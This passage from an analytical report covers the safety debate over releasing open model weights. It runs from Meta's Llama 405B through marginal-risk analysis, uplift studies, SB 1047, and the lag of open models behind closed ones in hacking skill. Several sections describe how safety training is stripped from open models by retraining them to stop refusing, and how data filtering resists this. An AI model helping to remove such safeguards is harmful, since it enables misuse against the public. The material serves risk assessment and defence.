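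The licence for Spark Open has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. Since that doesn't mean all developers, the model would probably not meet the criteria of a question that required no restriction on who can use it, and it would certainly not meet those of one that required an MIT, Apache or GPL licence. Meta calls the model "open-weight" throughout its announcement and never "open source", the distinction the Open Source Initiative had asked for.

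Version numbers could also make a question hard to resolve. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies Spark Open as version 1.2, which Meta had launched in August. Someone who asked in April whether Meta would release the weights of "Muse Spark" by the end of the year would now have to decide whether a later version counts.

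## The safety dispute over releasing the weights

While traders bet on the release of the 405B, other people argued about whether Meta should publish the weights. On the day of the release, Zuckerberg defended it in an open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", and Mowshowitz replied in the newsletter issue that reviewed the model. They disagreed more about future models than about the 405B. Mowshowitz was more than 99% sure that the 405B was safe enough, and he expected its release to do more good than harm unless one worried a great deal about helping China.

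### The case against release

The safety concern is that nobody can recall published weights. A hosting site can still take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a significant barrier to casual misuse, but the developer cannot delete or repair the copies people already have. If it finds a flaw, it can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. This is not an objection to releasing a harmless model, but the developer needs stronger evidence that the model is harmless than it would if it could withdraw it.

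Further training can also remove the safeguards. Meta trained the 405B to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it to comply again, and Meta also published a version without the safety training. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, said that his team could strip the safety training from the smaller 70B model in minutes for 50 cents. Users also find prompts that bypass the safeguards on closed models, and some companies let customers retrain those models. Ladish granted that most attackers had so far used GPT-4, but he said that OpenAI could shut down an obviously malicious version of its model, while Meta could not.

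A company can't shut down a malicious user without seeing what that user is doing, and Meta can't see what happens on other people's computers. Hosting companies can sometimes see what their users do, and many people would use the 405B through one because it is too large for a home computer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers may be able to arrange some monitoring there. Anyone running the model on their own servers would escape it. Even a company that keeps its weights private can't always identify misuse from its logs, because someone who asks a model to find security holes in a program may be planning an attack or trying to prevent one.

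Mowshowitz worried most about the precedent. He argued that if Meta kept releasing the weights of stronger models, one of them would eventually be dangerous, and tests like Meta's would probably miss the danger. In April Zuckerberg had named conditions under which he would keep a model closed. Mowshowitz found no such conditions in the letter and read it as a pledge to continue until somebody stopped Meta. He also acknowledged that the pledge might be hype, since Zuckerberg had no reason to sound hesitant until he wanted to withhold a model.

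The second reading was closer to the truth. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta had to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*), and Meta later kept its best models closed, so the precedent did not bind it. Other developers have since published much stronger models than the 405B, though nobody can say how much Meta's example influenced them.

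### Zuckerberg's case for release

Zuckerberg divided harms into unintentional and intentional. He thought openness would reduce unintentional harms because outsiders can inspect an open model and find its faults. He mentioned catastrophic scenarios once, calling them science fiction and classing most of them as unintentional harms, even though Mowshowitz complained that the letter ignored catastrophic risk.

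Zuckerberg holds up Linux as a model for the future of AI, and outside scrutiny has helped Linux. Mowshowitz replied that people who run Linux want it to be secure because they suffer if it isn't, whereas someone running an AI system may profit from a risk that falls on others. The benefit to research is better supported. Kapoor and colleagues note that several kinds of safety research require the weights, and that researchers cannot repeat an experiment on a closed model after its developer retires it. For other work, such as tracing a model's biases to their origin, researchers also need the training data, which Meta did not release.

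Zuckerberg also argued that open models prevent a few companies from holding all the power. Releasing a model's weights lets other people decide how it should behave and build competing products on it, but doesn't give them the means to train the next one. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that renting the chips alone to train the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million, and the 405B needed far more computation. Mowshowitz accepted that open models were useful and did not object to the 70B. He wanted an upper limit on what developers could publish, and thought Zuckerberg was arguing against a ban on all open models, which hardly anyone had proposed.

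Zuckerberg argued that defenders' greater computing power would protect against intentional harm. If everyone has similar models, he said, large institutions can run them on a bigger scale than a criminal can, much as Meta polices its own social networks. Mowshowitz answered that Meta succeeds there because its tools are better than the spammers', an advantage it would lose by giving them away. The analogy also requires a defender between the attacker and the victim. Meta can delete a fraudulent post before most users see it, but nobody is in that position when someone releases a pathogen.

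Zuckerberg's last argument was that China would steal closed models anyway, because they fit on a thumb drive and most technology companies guard them poorly. Mowshowitz agreed that security was poor and thought companies should improve it. He quoted the researcher Lennart Heim, who pointed out that releasing a model gives it to everyone, including criminals, while a thief keeps a stolen model secret. Heim added that a company can notice weights being copied out because the files are so large. Copying out the 405B's 810 gigabytes would take less than two hours at one gigabit per second, but more than a week if the company limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second.

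In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Meta's terms forbade military use, and Meta called the work unauthorised. The case shows that a licence does little to stop a foreign army from using a model. It is weaker evidence that Meta gave China something it lacked, because the model was small and old, and Chinese companies were already publishing good models of their own.

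### Marginal risk

People who disagreed about open weights were often comparing them with different things. Kapoor and colleagues propose a shared standard, marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with an open model beyond what they could already do with closed models, web search and other existing tools. An open model that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if Wikipedia describes it equally well.

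To estimate marginal risk, an analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, then establishes how much of the harm already occurs and what defences exist. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, asks how easily the defences could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The danger those six described might still be real, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

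The method does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues rate the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders can use the same models. This rating assumes that defenders will continue to have better access to the best tools. They rate the marginal risk as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models run on an ordinary laptop and made such images much easier to produce. Pineau, who had argued inside Meta for releasing Llama 2 widely, co-wrote the paper.

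### What Meta's tests found

Meta tested for uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. In its cyber study, 62 Meta employees, half of them specialists in attacking computer systems, tried to break into practice machines. They spent an hour on one challenge with only the internet, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405B. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge.

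The study was too small to rule out a useful effect on novices. If the 95% range around an estimate of 22% is symmetrical and includes zero, it also includes 44%. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice may explain part of the gain. But some volunteers may have been short of time by then because of other meetings, or reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers. Without a person directing it, the 405B found open services on a network but never broke in.

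*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the chemical and biological study, in which teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some scientific or operational experience. The control teams used only the internet, while the rest also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, consult hundreds of scientific papers and run calculations. Specialists scored the plans on criteria such as accuracy, detail and chance of success, and the teams with Llama did not score significantly higher. Meta says it used a preliminary study to work out how large a sample it needed, but it does not publish the number of teams or their scores, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the study might have missed.

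Mowshowitz objected that such tests mean little unless the participants get a version of the model that never refuses requests, since attackers will make one. Wan and colleagues used such a version to test whether the model could write deceptive messages, but they do not mention one in their account of the hacking study, and Meta does not mention one in its account of the weapons study. If the model refused some requests, the results understate what an attacker could get from it.

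Other early studies had similar weaknesses. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which 15 groups planned biological attacks, some with a 2023 language model and some without. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly, but 15 groups is a very small sample. The paper criticises this line of research for never defining what counts as uplift, and proposes setting in advance who may take part and how serious the planned attack must be.

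A written plan also leaves out the manual work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI models from mid-2025. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer. The models made no significant difference to how many novices completed a core set of tasks. Since these models were a year newer than the 405B, this is the best evidence that Meta's model gave novices little practical help with biology. The study does not cover trained biologists or the models of late 2026.

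### The law in 2024

California's legislators needed a rule that a company could apply before it had any test results, so SB 1047 used the amount of computation. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. For the 405B and its 15.6 trillion training tokens, that gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

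This agrees with the figure Meta published and is 38% of the threshold, so SB 1047 would not have covered the 405B. That makes the May rumour that the bill had changed Meta's plans even less plausible. Mowshowitz expected the bill to cover the largest Llama 4 model.

The bill would have required developers of covered models to follow a written safety plan and to be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Supporters of open models feared that a developer would be liable for what other people did with an altered copy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost even though smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

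The federal government did not restrict open weights either. On 30 July, a week after Meta's release, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised against restrictions for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks and be ready to act if they grew. Two years later Washington debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), which argues for openness.

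### Testing what an attacker could make

OpenAI came closer than Meta to the test Mowshowitz had asked for. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers altered the larger of its gpt-oss models as an attacker might, before the company published the models' weights in August 2025. They retrained it until it almost never refused, then trained it further on biology and on hacking exercises. They assumed an attacker who could spend more than a million dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

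The altered model scored below o3, OpenAI's closed model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach that level either, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On outside biology tests, the altered model beat DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, by three to five points. The extra training barely improved its hacking ability, and it failed every simulated network attack unless the researchers gave it hints.

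Wallace and colleagues concluded that release would add little risk, but they warned against judging every release only by its marginal risk. If ten developers in turn each publish a model four points better than the last, each release looks unimportant, but together they add forty points. Assessments of marginal risk miss this total because every release raises the baseline for the next one, so developers also need a fixed limit.

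Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on sensitive biology from the training data, at most about 9% of the documents, and trained models from scratch on the rest. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also withstood retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and were more than ten times as resistant as models with earlier safeguards.

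A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds through a search tool, and every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried failed when they combined access to such information with retraining. Their models had only 6.9 billion parameters, about a sixtieth of the 405B's size. The filter probably has to be thorough, because OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on its biology scores. Filtering is less promising against hacking, which depends heavily on general programming skill that a developer wants the model to have.

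### How far open models trail closed ones

The marginal risk of an open model depends partly on how long people have been able to use an equally good closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between an open model's release and that of the first public closed model with at least the same score. The 405B was 71 days behind, which puts the matching closed release on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4o. The best open model in December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind.

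Other estimates are longer, especially for hacking. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. For 2026, Epoch AI finds an average of four months on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a separate hacking estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute.

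| Source of the 2026 estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, for 3 December | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in Semafor | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures depend on how the lag is measured. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky run. Since benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, this can exaggerate the lag. Counting from public release can understate it, because companies may have had equally good models in private for some time.

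In 2026 the lag gave defenders time to find vulnerabilities. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 has abilities similar to Mythos Preview's and weak safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if open ones look dangerous. But Epoch AI, which does not sell models, found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model at hacking.

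The defenders thus had a head start of about four months. But after a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a fix and users have to install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered. The model worked out from the fixes how to attack users who didn't have them yet, and the computing cost about $1,000.

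Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders have the better tools. That now holds for only a few months at a time, and only for defenders to whom the closed companies give early access. Closed models have since advanced, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 on the index Raschka uses, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If open models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, then by June or July 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as the best public models of December 2026. Meta could not prevent that by keeping its own models closed, because Chinese developers now publish the strongest open ones. Six or seven months is probably enough for a browser maker to repair most of its software, but probably not for a hospital that runs ten-year-old equipment.
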